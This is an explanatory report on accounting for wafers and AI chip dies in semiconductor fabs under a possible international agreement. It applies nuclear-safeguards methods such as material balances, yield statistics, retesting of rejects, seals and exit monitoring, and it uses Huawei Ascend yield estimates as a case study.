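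Most of the wafers that finished this month therefore started about three months ago, so dividing the 9,600 finished wafers by this month's 10,000 starts would compare different groups of wafers. A better estimate of the line yield divides the 9,600 finished wafers by all 9,850 that left the line, which gives 97.5%.

Comparing the 10,000 starts with the OECD's capacity data would also require a conversion, because the OECD counts in 200 mm wafer equivalents. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer, so 10,000 starts become 22,500.

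The ten missing wafers are 0.03% of the book inventory. Inspectors could learn very little from a gap of that proportion in a stock of plutonium solution. At the small plant in the earlier example, sigma MUF was about 3.8 kg. A ten-gram shortfall there would be less than 1/300 of that, and no investigation could establish whether the ten grams had ever existed.

The ten wafers certainly existed, because each has its own code and a record of its start, but none has an entry for completion or scrap. Inspectors would treat the gap as an anomaly and trace each wafer, as they would at a nuclear plant that handles only discrete items.

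They should compare the lists of codes as well as the totals. Suppose 12 wafers on the book list are missing from the count, and the count includes two wafers that are not on the list. The totals still differ by ten, but there are 14 wafers to explain. If 12 were missing and 12 unlisted ones had turned up, the totals would match, and comparing them alone would not reveal the problem.

For each missing code, inspectors would look up the last tool that handled the wafer, the carrier it was in and the staff on duty. The wafer might have broken without anyone recording it, in which case there should be fragments or a fault report. It might be inside a tool under repair, or in a laboratory where engineers are examining a defect. It might have left just before midnight, but someone recorded its completion just after. Inspectors can check each of these explanations against something physical or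 another record.

The timing of a discrepancy also hints at its cause. Tools check the slots in each carrier, so the fab should normally notice an unexpected gap when the carrier next reaches a tool. If a wafer is still missing at the end of the month, the whole carrier may be missing, or someone may have ignored the alert or edited the record.

This month's closing stock is next month's opening stock, so the next balance starts from 30,140 and the ten wafers drop out of it. Inspectors would need a separate, permanent list of unresolved codes. Without it, an operator could lose ten wafers every month and each new balance would still show a gap of only ten.

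### The die ledger

The 9,600 finished wafers go on to test and dicing. For simplicity, we assume this area is empty at the start and end of the month. With 60 die sites per wafer and a die yield of 60%, its ledger is as follows.

| Wafer test and dicing | Dies |
|---|---|
| Die sites on 9,600 finished wafers | 576,000 |
| Good dies | − 345,600 |
| Reject dies | − 230,400 |
| Missing | 0 |

The zero doesn't show that every die is accounted for if the operator calculated the rejects by subtraction, like the waste in the earlier example. Suppose someone takes 5,000 good dies and the operator reports only the remaining 340,600. Subtracting that from the total of 576,000 gives 235,400 rejects, so nothing appears to be missing. The reported yield falls from 60% to 59.1%, which could easily have an innocent cause.

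If someone counted the rejects separately, they would find 230,400 where the books list 235,400, and the missing 5,000 would show up.

The way chipmakers handle diced wafers makes such a count practical. They commonly stick the wafer to an adhesive film stretched across a frame, and the film holds the dies in place after sawing. A machine then picks off the good dies and leaves the rejects. At 60% yield, the average frame is left with 24 dies and 36 gaps, and an inspector can compare the gaps with the test record.

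Inspectors could check a random sample of the 9,600 frames. Someone who wants 5,000 good dies has to take them from at least 139 frames, since an average frame has only 36 good dies. By the sampling formula the IAEA uses for cans of plutonium, checking 205 frames chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one of the 139. Taking a few dies from every frame makes the theft easier to find, unlike taking a little plutonium from every can, because each frame then has a visible gap where the books list a reject.

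This works only if the operator keeps the frames until inspectors have chosen their sample and nobody has filled the gaps with other dies. Even then, it shows only that the rejects are present, not that they are faulty.

The ten wafers missing from the line would have carried 600 die sites, or about 360 good dies at 60% yield. Because they never reached the test area, the die ledger could balance even though they are missing. Inspectors therefore need both ledgers. Staff record 9,600 wafers leaving the line and arriving at test, and this count connects the two ledgers.

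### Wafers that complicate the count

Some wafers on the line will never become products. Fabs use test and monitor wafers to check a tool's settings or to measure how many stray particles it leaves. They also put dummy wafers in the empty places in some furnaces to keep the heat and gas flow even. A fab can strip, polish and reuse many of these wafers, but it must not record each reuse as a new wafer start.

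The worked month covers only product wafers. A real ledger would need a separate column for other wafers, because leaving them out would make it easy for the operator to hide a loss. The operator could claim that the ten missing wafers had become monitor wafers, subtract ten from the book inventory and report a balance of zero. If monitor wafers have their own column, the same entry adds ten to it, and inspectors will expect to find ten more monitor wafers at the count.

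The code on a wafer may not show which column the wafer belongs in, because SEMI's T7 marking standard covers both patterned and unpatterned wafers. Inspecting the surface usually would, since wafers of half-built processors have a pattern that plain monitor wafers lack.

Scrapped wafers also need their own account, because engineers may keep some of them to find out what went wrong. The IAEA classifies nuclear material that an operator stores but cannot currently recover as retained waste. This material comes off the area's inventory but remains under safeguards, and the operator keeps a running total of it. The 250 scrapped wafers could go into a similar account until inspectors see the operator destroy them.

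If an exposure comes out badly, a fab can wash off the light-sensitive coating and repeat the step. The wafer still counts as one start, so counting exposures would overstate output. Engineers may separate a few wafers from their lot for this kind of rework. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting chips for traceability*, Dieter Rathei, the head of the software company DR Yield, says that unique wafer codes make it possible to follow these wafers. Siemens warns that split lots and gaps in the manufacturing execution system can make a chip's history impossible to recover, though it has an interest in saying so.

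If three wafers are moved from a lot of 25 to a new one, the operator should enter a decrease of three for the old lot and an increase of three for the new lot. If a clerk enters only the decrease, the count will be three higher than the book inventory. Inspectors who track wafer codes can resolve this quickly, because all three codes are on the list of starts.

Wafers that engineers rescue by hand after a fault are harder to classify. According to SEMI's proposal, none of the existing E90 statuses fits a wafer that has completed processing in this way. The proposal would add a status for reworked wafers, with approval targeted for June 2027.

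Engineering runs are batches made to try out a new design or process. They may produce few working chips, but they should count as product whenever they carry a design that the agreement controls. The same applies to development fabs, and 145 of the 1,433 fabs in the OECD's database are research or pilot lines. A ledger would have to begin no later than a fab's "first silicon", the first wafers that go through the entire process to check that everything works. The OECD classes a fab as in production from that point.

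Chip designers sometimes share a wafer to reduce the cost of prototypes, and the ledger would then need a separate site count for each design. One wafer might carry 30 sites for an AI processor and 90 for a smaller chip. Sharing is less practical for the largest processors because a standard lithography machine exposes at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²) at a time, and a die the size of the H100's takes up nearly all of that area.

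More commonly, a fab makes different products on different wafers. The ledger should still cover all the wafers. Otherwise an operator could reclassify ten missing AI wafers as phone-chip wafers, just as it could with monitor wafers.

Transfers between sites can create gaps even when both sites' books are correct. Suppose the line has shipped all 9,600 finished wafers by the end of the month, but one carrier of 25 is still on a lorry, so the test site has received 9,575. Both ledgers balance, but neither site counts the 25 wafers in its inventory.

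Cain and colleagues recommend that a state's software match every nuclear shipment to its receipt and prompt an investigation if no receipt appears within a set time. The software has to allow for one shipment being recorded as several receipts, and for several shipments being recorded as one. Exports are harder to match because the exporting state does not have the receiver's accounts and must ask its trading partner for confirmation.

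Finished AI wafers currently have few possible destinations, which should make the accounting easier. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used for frontier AI chips, and that no alternative exists at a comparable scale or yield. Scher and Thiergart's measures also include a documented chain of custody, in which firms record each transfer and storage of components along the supply chain.

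### Wafer marks, wafer maps and on-die codes

The code that identifies a wafer is a small pattern of dots, usually made with a laser. Under T7 it goes on the back. Barcodesoft, which sells software for making these codes, gives the size as 1 mm by 4 mm. The code contains an eight-character wafer number and two characters for the wafer supplier, who assigns the number. Inspectors could therefore compare the fab's starts with a list the fab did not write. The mark stops being useful once the wafer is in pieces, and it disappears earlier if the packager grinds the back of the wafer to make thinner chips.

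A wafer map identifies each die by its position. PDF Solutions' *SEMI E142* describes a standard format for these maps, which can hold detailed information about every die on a wafer. The format also covers the frames, strips and trays that hold dies later, so the operator can still track a die by its position after dicing. But the map puts no mark on the die itself. If somebody swaps two unmarked dies in a tray, the map will be wrong and nobody will be able to tell by looking. Onto Innovation, which makes inspection equipment, points out that establishing a part's origin depends on accurate records until the part has a physical marker.

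Many digital chips also carry an electronic code. According to Semiconductor Engineering, test equipment normally writes it into the die during wafer test, before dicing, and the code contains the lot, wafer number, position on the wafer and test program. In an example from Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers*, the lot, wafer number and coordinates fit into a 64-bit number.

This code could connect a finished chip to the die ledger. If inspectors found an AI chip in a data centre, they could read its code and look up the wafer and site it came from. If the ledger listed that site as a reject, or the wafer as scrap, they would have strong evidence that the books were false.

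The code is less useful for counting rejects. A die has to work well enough to respond before its code can be read, and many rejects don't. A die removed before wafer test may never receive a code. Semiconductor Engineering also reports that the memory storing these codes is becoming unreliable as manufacturing processes shrink. Chip designers are moving to circuits that derive a unique number from random variations in the silicon. This number can distinguish one die from another, but it doesn't contain the die's wafer or position, so the chipmaker has to record which wafer and position each number belongs to.

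Packagers add their own codes. A camera reads a code on the substrate (the base on which the die sits) at each stage of assembly. At the end, the packager puts a barcode on the package and links it to the substrate's code. With a complete set of links, inspectors could trace a package back to its dies and the dies back to their wafers.

The operator controls most of these records. Under E90 the tools supply information about wafers, but the factory's own system manages it. At wafer test, the chipmaker or its contractor decides what to write into each die and keeps the list.

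Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC almost certainly has an identity code on file for every AI chip it has made. This is an inference from industry practice, and TSMC has not confirmed it. Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which would expose any later change to the codes without revealing any of them.

The fingerprint would not help if the list had been false from the start. Cankaya considers that scenario contrived, because someone would have had to plan secret production before governments took much interest in it. The argument is reasonable for chips that already exist but weaker for chips made under a future agreement, because an operator would know in advance that inspectors would use the list.

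Other companies' records offer some protection. The wafer supplier can confirm how many blanks it delivered, and an independent packager can confirm how many finished wafers arrived. Scrap and work in progress usually have no outside record, so inspectors would have to examine those wafers directly.

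## Could good dies be hidden in reported yield loss and scrap?

Inspectors can count dies exactly, but they rely on the operator to report which ones work. In the worked month, the finished wafers carried 576,000 die sites, and the operator reported a die yield of 60%. If the true yield was 61%, the operator has 5,760 good dies recorded as rejects. Both ledgers still balance, because they are checked only for whether each die site appears once, as a good die or as a reject.

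Inspectors could look for signs of hidden good dies in the yield figures or in the rejects themselves. The figures are easier to check, but they are a poor guide.

### How much an honest yield varies

If every die failed independently of the others, like tosses of a biased coin, the number of good dies would have a standard deviation of:

σ = √(N × p × (1 − p))

The standard deviation of the number of good dies is σ = √(Np(1 − p)), where N is the number of die sites and p is the yield. For 576,000 sites and a 60% yield, σ is about 372 dies, or less than a tenth of a percentage point of yield. Hiding 5,760 good dies would lower the reported count by more than 15σ, which inspectors could hardly miss.

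But dies don't fail independently. A dirty tool or a badly set exposure can spoil dies on all 25 wafers in a lot. If yields vary between lots with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points (an invented figure), that is 45 dies in a lot of 1,500 die sites. The month's 9,600 wafers make up 384 lots, so if the lots vary independently, the standard deviation for the month is 45 × √384, or about 882 dies.

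Other causes affect every lot at once. A supplier may deliver a slightly less pure chemical, or engineers may change a process setting. If such causes typically move the whole month's yield by one percentage point, they add a standard deviation of 5,760 dies, the same number the operator wants to hide. Averaging over more lots doesn't reduce this variation, because the shift is the same in all of them.

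Under the nuclear rule, the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is about 3.3 sigma.

| What varies | Standard deviation | Smallest reliably detectable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each die independently | 372 dies | 1,200 dies |
| Each lot, by 3 points | 882 dies | 2,900 dies |
| The whole month, by 1 point | 5,760 dies | 19,000 dies |

A fab with a very steady process might come close to the second row. If the whole month's yield often moves by a percentage point, the third row applies, and inspectors can reliably detect a loss only if it reaches about 5.5% of the month's good dies. An operator who hid 5,760 dies in one month would have roughly a one-in-four chance of setting off the alarm.

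Waiting longer helps only if the shifts partly cancel. If each month's shift is independent of the last, the standard deviation over a year is about 20,000 dies, and inspectors could detect a loss of 66,000, or 1.6% of the year's good dies. If one shift persists all year, the detectable loss stays at 5.5%, or 227,000 dies over the year. Systematic error has the same effect in a plutonium plant.

All of these calculations assume that inspectors know what yield to expect. At a nuclear plant they can test a scale with a known weight, but nobody can supply a standard wafer with a known yield. Inspectors would base their expectation on the operator's earlier reports. If the operator had understated the yield by one percentage point since the fab opened, those reports would show no shift to detect.

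Wafer maps give inspectors some help in spotting good dies reported as failures, because real failures form patterns. Dies near the edge of a wafer fail more often, a scratch ruins a line of adjacent dies, and a flaw in the photomask repeats at the same place in every exposure. Relabelling good dies as failures at random would blur these patterns. An operator who knew that inspectors were checking could instead use software to choose good dies near the edge or next to real failures.

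### Why a new process leaves more room

Engineers often model yield from the density of defects. The simplest model assumes that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a die:

Y = e^(−A × D)

A is the area of the die and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. A × D is the average number of fatal defects per die, and the formula gives the chance that a die has none. Larger dies have lower yields because a larger area is more likely to contain a fatal defect.

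Epoch AI uses this reasoning to compare a phone chip with an AI processor. If a 137 mm² phone chip had a 70% yield, there would be about 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre. An 800 mm² die made on the same process would have a yield of only 12%.

Inspectors might hope to use such a calculation to check a reported yield. But real defects tend to cluster, so some dies catch several while others escape. A common alternative allows for this:

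Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

A smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2, the same phone chip yield of 70% implies a yield of 22% for the large die. An honest operator could plausibly report either 12% or 22%, and a fab would get nearly twice as many AI chips from the same number of wafers at 22%.

An error in the defect density matters more when the yield is lower. The next table applies the simple model to a case where the true defect density is 10% lower than the operator's reports imply.

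| Reported yield | True yield | Unreported good dies, as a share of those reported |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.0% | 1% |
| 60% | 63.1% | 5% |
| 30% | 33.8% | 13% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 17% |

At a 20% yield there are also four rejects for every good die, so a given number of mislabelled dies makes up a smaller share of the rejects than at a higher yield.

The operator could also hide good dies by not reporting improvements in yield, which should rise as a fab gains experience and removes sources of defects. If the defect density in the worked example falls by 10%, the yield rises from 60% to 63.1%. If the operator keeps reporting 60%, about 18,000 good dies a month go unrecorded, and the reported yield looks stable. Inspectors would have to argue that the process should have improved by now, but an honest fab with technical problems would have the same record.

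### Estimates for Huawei's Ascend chips

These problems would be especially serious in China. Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes processor dies for them. Public estimates of the yield come mainly from unnamed industry sources and investment banks.

In November 2024, Reuters' sources put the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910C at 20%, according to Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024), which also mentions a reported 50% for the older 910B. Two people later told the Financial Times that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had doubled in about a year to nearly 40%, as quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100*. Huawei was aiming for 60%, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*.

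Other estimates were lower. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, gave a figure of 20% for fully functional dies on SMIC's 7 nm process, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. An analyst at Mizuho Securities estimated around 30% for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Morgan Stanley estimated 30% for the 910B and expected 70% by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

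Some of these figures may measure different things. The 910C combines two 910B dies in one package, and CSIS's sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. If 40% of dies pass wafer test and 75% of those survive packaging, 30% of the original dies end up in working chips. The Financial Times and Mizuho could both be right if one counted before packaging and the other after. The 20% from CSIS is harder to reconcile with either.

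A ledger should show twice as many good dies at a 40% yield as at a 20% yield. Epoch AI puts each 910C logic die at about 665 mm², so a 300 mm wafer has room for about 80. If the 9,600 wafers finished in the worked example's month carried this die, they would have about 768,000 die sites. A 20% yield would give about 154,000 good dies, and a 40% yield about 307,000. That number of wafers is realistic, since *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025.

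Working backwards from the number of chips sold wouldn't help much either. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls, so some of its chips contain dies that SMIC didn't make. They also expected SMIC to make more dies in 2025 than Huawei could use, because high-bandwidth memory was scarce. Good dies waiting for memory don't appear in sales figures, and a ledger would have to count them as stock.

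Published yield figures also go out of date quickly. Morgan Stanley's forecast implies that yield will rise by an average of about 1.7 percentage points a month. At the example fab's volume, an operator who always reported the previous month's yield as the current one would hide about 9,600 good dies a month.

Yields for 2026 are even less certain. Epoch AI says that Huawei's new Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 mm² each, and thinks Huawei probably made them smaller to improve the yield. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) argues that smaller dies and advanced packaging would let Chinese companies reach reasonable yields. Under the simple model, a process that yields 20% to 40% for a 665 mm² die would yield 38% to 58% for a 400 mm² one. But Epoch AI says that SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process, N+3, while TrendForce describes the older N+2 as China's advanced process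 with the best stability and yield. The 950's yield could therefore be below that range, and there doesn't appear to be a published estimate of it.

### Dies that partly work

The estimates also disagree because a die that fails may still be usable. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* discusses a one-in-five yield for another Chinese designer's chips. It explains that the other four may be defective or may only miss a speed or voltage target, and that the company could use some of them in lesser products. Tom's Hardware's earlier *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* questions whether a similar figure for the 910B was understood correctly, since making the chip at a true 20% yield would be financially unreasonable.

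Large AI processors are mostly many copies of one block, so designers include more blocks than they plan to sell. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 main processing blocks, but the fastest version ships with 132 switched on and another version with 114. A die with a few dead blocks can therefore still sell at full price, and one with more can sell as a cheaper product.

The line between a product and a reject is then a commercial decision. If demand is weak, a chipmaker may throw away dies that it would sell in a shortage. If a quarter of the 230,400 rejects in the worked month would run with some blocks switched off, there would be 57,600 usable dies among them, ten times as many as the operator could hide by understating yield by one percentage point. The operator can call these dies rejects without falsifying any test results.

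An agreement would need its own definition of a good die. It could set a minimum computing capacity and count every die above it as a product, whether or not the chipmaker has a buyer. The ledger would have at least three categories: full products, reduced products and dies below the minimum. It would also have to record when a die changes category, because a chipmaker might store partly working dies for a year and then sell them in a cheaper chip.

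In nuclear accounting, the IAEA similarly distinguishes scrap, which is rejected material that the plant can recycle, from waste. Clean scrap can go straight back into the process, while dirty scrap may first need purifying. A partly working die is closest to clean scrap because the chipmaker can use it as it is, so it should stay on the books.

### Counting and destroying the rejects

If the operator has to keep every reject on its film frame, the count described earlier will reveal any good dies the operator has already taken. But the operator could instead leave good dies on the frames, labeled as rejects, and take them after the count.

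Inspectors can prevent this by counting all 230,400 rejects and then watching the operator crush them, which also destroys any good dies among them. The operator then gains nothing by overstating the rejects, and inspectors don't need to know the true yield to check the balance. They only have to confirm that every die was shipped, is still in stock or has been destroyed.

An 814 mm² die at full wafer thickness weighs about 1.5 g, so a month's rejects weigh a manageable amount, about 340 kg, or less if the packager has ground the wafers thinner. The main objection will probably come from the fab's engineers, who study failed dies to find out what went wrong. They could keep a limited number of failed dies, recorded in a separate account, with a deadline for returning them.

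IAEA rules let an operator record nuclear material as a measured discard only if it has measured the material, or estimated the amount from measurements, and disposed of it in a way that makes it unsuitable for further nuclear use. An operator that returns retained waste (stored material that it couldn't previously recover) to the process must record an inventory increase.

For a fab, a measured discard would be a die that inspectors had counted and seen destroyed, and retained waste would be the dies that engineers keep. Inspectors can count whole rejects without error, whereas the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 4% in the balance for a separate scrap store and much more for waste. But a pile of rejects may contain thousands of working processors.

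Scrapped wafers need the same treatment. If the operator reports 250 scrapped wafers but has secretly finished 100 of them, it gains about 3,600 good dies at a 60% yield. Inspectors should therefore see the remains of all 250. If wafers have shattered, inspectors can weigh the pieces instead. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 g, so 250 weigh about 32 kg, and a 1% error in the total would equal two or three wafers.

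Weight alone would not prove that the fragments came from AI wafers, because broken monitor wafers weigh the same. Inspectors would have to examine the pattern on a sample of the pieces. They should also insist that the operator crush the fragments, because a wafer that breaks near the end of the line may still carry dozens of intact dies.

### Retesting a random sample

If the operator can't destroy all the rejects promptly, inspectors can have some of them tested again. Let f be the share of rejects that actually work. The chance that a random sample of n dies contains none of them is (1 − f)^n. To keep that chance down to β, inspectors need a sample of:

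n = ln β / ln(1 − f)

In the example, 5,760 of the 230,400 rejects are good, so f is 2.5%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, β is 0.05 and n is about 119. Testing only 119 rejects would probably expose a one-percentage-point lie about the yield, which monthly variation could otherwise hide.

Inspectors need a larger sample when fewer dies are hidden. They would need 689 retests to have the same chance of catching 1,000 mislabelled dies, and about 6,900 to catch 100. A low yield also requires a larger sample. At a 20% yield, the same 5,760 dies would be mixed with many more genuine rejects, and the sample would double to 239.

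Inspectors should either spread their sample of rejected dies across many wafers or pay special attention to wafers with unusually low yields. Testing every reject on five whole wafers would be convenient and cover about 120 dies, but the operator could concentrate its false reports on 160 wafers, claiming that none of their dies worked. Five wafers chosen at random would have only about an 8% chance of including one of those 160, and inspectors would need 179 wafers for a 95% chance.

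Finding one working die among the rejects may not prove that good dies were hidden. Wafer tests are sometimes wrong, for example when a probe doesn't touch a contact properly, and a die that barely fails one day may pass the next. If 1% of honest rejects passed a second test, a sample of 119 would contain at least one about 70% of the time. Inspectors could allow for this by testing 400 dies and raising the alarm only if eight or more passed. This would give a false alarm in about 5% of honest months and a 97% chance of detecting the one-point lie.

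The 1% is also invented, and inspectors would have to measure the real figure. They could watch the operator test some wafers twice, before the operator knows which of those wafers the inspectors will use for the comparison.

The retest also has to be independent. If inspectors use the operator's machine and test programme, the operator can make a good die fail twice. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists equipment validation among the methods nuclear inspectors use against deception. Fab inspectors could check the tester with dies they already know to be good or bad. They would still need a test programme from the chip's designer, which may regard both the programme and the yield as trade secrets.

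Neither counting nor retesting catches an operator who replaces the good dies with genuine rejects, because the frame looks full and the substitutes fail the second test. The substitutes could come from scrapped wafers, since the month's 250 contained 15,000 die sites, or from old rejects that nobody had destroyed. Promptly destroying both scrapped wafers and rejected dies cuts off this supply.

The operator could also make the swap later, by sending rejects to the packager as good dies and keeping the working ones. The packages would fail their final test, and the loss would appear as poor packaging yield. A few extra failures would not stand out if packaging loss were already 25%, the figure CSIS's sources gave for the 910C. Inspectors would therefore have to count, sample and destroy failed packages too. An independent packager could help by testing some dies on arrival, before its own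 process could have damaged them.

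## Could seals, cameras and exit checks keep track of wafers between counts?

A count shows where wafers and dies are on one day, but not what happens to them before the next count. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem, and a full stocktaking is too slow to repeat continuously. They instead measure the material once, shut it in a container or room, and check later whether anyone has opened it.

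Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to preserve continuity of knowledge, the unbroken assurance that what they verified has not changed since. Göttsche and Glaser, in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, a collection on verifying warhead reductions, distinguish this from chain of custody, the process of sealing, watching and recording. Inspectors can follow the process correctly and still lose the assurance, for example if a camera fails overnight.

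### What a seal proves

A seal shows whether someone has opened the thing it closes but, unlike a lock, doesn't have to keep anyone out. Seals cost from a few cents to thousands of dollars, and Göttsche and Glaser warn that someone with enough skill, time and money can defeat any of them.

Once a seal is broken, inspectors can no longer rely on it as evidence that the contents are untouched. A forklift may have snagged it, staff may have cut it in an emergency, or someone may have stolen the contents. Inspectors have to look inside to find out whether anything is missing.

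An intact seal doesn't prove that the contents are untouched. Someone may have cut through the side of the container, opened the seal and closed it again, or fitted a counterfeit. One remedy is a tamper-indicating enclosure, a container whose walls also show any damage. Another is to point a camera at the seal, so that a cheat has to defeat two different technologies. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists a newly approved dual system of this kind at a dry storage facility in Brazil.

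Once continuity is lost, inspectors have to measure again. In a fab, the amount of work would depend on what was behind the seal. For a carrier of finished wafers, they could read the codes on the 25 wafers and look at the patterned surfaces. For good dies on film frames, they would compare the frames with the wafer maps and read the electronic codes on a sample of the dies.

If seals or cameras failed, a store of reject dies would be the hardest to verify again, because neither a recount nor a retest would reveal that someone had taken working dies and left dead ones in their place. Inspectors should therefore guard the reject store at least as carefully as the finished wafers, even though the operator records its contents as worthless.

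### The IAEA's seals and cameras

Baker reports that the IAEA verified about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020. The agency's 2025 report gives a combined total for all types of safeguards equipment, about 55,600 active items at the end of June 2025. This equipment cost more than €259 million and is spread across IAEA headquarters and 59 states. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 in-field verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

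Seals and monitoring equipment are also changing in ways that would help in a fab. Inspectors used to send the IAEA's older metal seals back to headquarters for checking, but they can verify the replacement on the spot. A newer electronic seal is in use at eight facilities, and the agency finished designing a wireless version in 2024. Unattended cameras and radiation sensors can send their data to headquarters, so inspectors don't have to visit to collect it. Deep-learning software now helps inspectors review camera images at seven facilities in Canada.

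At some storage sites, the IAEA now relies on laser curtains instead of a seal on each cask. A laser curtain detects anything that enters a defined area, and the IAEA describes it as an efficient alternative to individual seals. By the end of 2024, it had installed such systems at five facilities.

### Sealing the wafer carriers

The worked month's 30,000 wafers in progress would fill 1,200 carriers of 25. Each wafer spends about 90 days on the line and goes through more than 1,400 steps, by the count given earlier. A tool can sometimes do several steps in a row, so assume that the fab opens each carrier only 800 times:

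1,200 carriers × 800 openings ÷ 90 days ≈ 10,700 openings a day

If each of the 1,400 steps needed a separate opening, the figure would be about 18,700. Even the lower figure comes to 3.9 million a year, more than 150 times the number of seals the IAEA verified worldwide.

On average, each seal would last less than three hours. An inspector could not attend every opening, so the seals would have to be electronic and work automatically. The IAEA says its surveillance systems and electronic seals were available more than 99.9% of the time, a figure it bases on the number of failures divided by the number of uses. If one use in a thousand failed on the line, inspectors would have about 11 failures to explain every day.

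Seals would also give no protection while wafers are out of their carrier, which is when they are easiest to divert. The fab opens a carrier whenever a tool has to process the wafers inside, so a seal could only show that the carrier had stayed closed between tools. An electronic seal might still be useful because it records when the carrier was opened, and inspectors could compare those times with the records in the fab's software. An opening when no tool was due to receive the carrier would stand out.

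Cameras have a similar weakness. Göttsche and Glaser find surveillance most effective in storage areas, where little happens and there is little footage to review. On the production line, a camera would mostly record closed boxes arriving at machines on schedule. It would not show a wafer going missing inside a machine.

Seals make more sense where wafers, dies or equipment stay still. The table below estimates how many seals the example fab would need each month, assuming boxes of blank wafers and cassettes of film frames also hold 25 each.

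| Where | Seals a month | When inspectors or staff would open them |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafer store | 400 | When the wafers go to the line |
| Finished wafers, in store and in transit | 384 | On arrival at the test site |
| Reject dies on film frames | 384 | When inspectors count or destroy the dies |
| Idle tools | A few | When the tool returns to service |

This comes to about 1,170 seals a month, or 14,000 a year. Even without sealing anything on the line itself, one fab would need more than half as many seals as the IAEA verifies in a year. Inspectors could use fewer by putting one seal on a full lorry or on the door of a full storeroom. The reject store would receive about 320 frames a day, so the operator could fill one bay at a time and let inspectors close it with a laser curtain.

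Sealing idle tools follows existing practice, because the IAEA already seals critical equipment as well as nuclear material. If an operator said a lithography machine was out of use, a seal would show whether anyone had restarted it. This would be one of the cheapest checks in the fab and cover every wafer the machine might have processed.

### The building as the container

The building is the only practical container for the production line. Göttsche and Glaser note that an entire room can serve as a tamper-indicating enclosure. Inspectors would let wafers move freely inside and monitor everything that crossed the boundary.

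The United States and the Soviet Union used exit checks to help verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. American monitors watched the exits of a plant at Votkinsk in Russia, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and continued to make the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. Soviet monitors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

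In the monitoring Baker describes, each side sent 30 people to live and work near the other's plant, but they did not go inside. A fence with sensors, or cameras and motion detectors, covered the perimeter. Anything large enough to contain a banned missile had to leave through one of a few designated exits, with advance notice. The monitors looked at each object, measured or weighed it, and used an X-ray scanner if they were still unsure.

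This worked because the monitors could ignore anything smaller than a missile stage, including people, bags and most vehicles. An H100-sized die is less than 3 cm across. The 5,760 good dies that an operator could hide by understating the yield by one percentage point would weigh under 9 kg and take up less than four litres without packing, so one person could carry them out in a rucksack.

Göttsche and Glaser say perimeter monitoring is harder for nuclear material than for missiles partly because the objects are smaller. A detector at the door can at least pick up radiation from nuclear material, but silicon emits nothing useful, so guards would have to search people or X-ray their bags. Because every phone and laptop also contains dies, the site would probably have to ban personal electronics. The IAEA avoids searching people and vehicles, and an agreement would have to give fab inspectors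 that power explicitly.

Exit checks would work better before dicing. Those 5,760 good dies would take up 160 whole wafers at 36 per wafer, or six full carriers and part of a seventh. If dicing happened in a separate building, monitors at the fab would mainly look for fragile discs 30 cm across. Someone could break a wafer and carry out the pieces, but would lose dies along every break. Cutting wafers cleanly would require a dicing saw, and a fab that didn't dice its own wafers would have no reason to list one among its declared equipment.

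Monitors could also strengthen the ledger even if they don't catch anyone removing material. Göttsche and Glaser describe a large uranium enrichment plant whose operator secretly makes enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Monitors could easily miss the small cylinders of it leaving the plant, but the plant's normal output of low-enriched uranium falls noticeably. They can detect that shortfall by measuring what goes in and out.

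In the fab, monitors would count 10,000 blank wafers going to the line, and 9,600 finished wafers and 250 scrapped wafers leaving it. Work in progress should therefore have risen by 150, from 30,000 to 30,150. If someone smuggled ten wafers out past the monitors, their figure would still be 30,150, but the stocktaking would find 30,140. The operator could not hide the difference by changing its own record of starts and shipments.

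Göttsche and Glaser point out that monitors at the perimeter cannot detect what is happening inside, so an operator could build up a secret stock and then remove it all at once. They also put the cost of INF inspections at about half the IAEA's budget at the time. Those inspections ended in 2001, and inspectors have had little experience with the method since.

### Baker's layered design

Baker's 2023 design assigns several checks to each way of cheating, because he assumes that any single check could fail. He wrote it to show that inspectors could verify chip accounts mainly with methods that have precedents in nuclear arms control, not to recommend that particular design.

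| How an operator might cheat | Checks in Baker's design |
|---|---|
| Making more chips than it reports on declared machines | Instruments on the machines or their power supply, monitoring of purchased materials, exit monitoring |
| Using undeclared machines inside a declared fab | Inspections for such machines, checks of the building's layout, monitoring of purchased machines and materials, monitoring of entrances and exits |
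| Taking chips from storage | Random checks of listed chips, video surveillance |
| Pretending to destroy chips | Inspectors at the destruction, unattended surveillance equipment |

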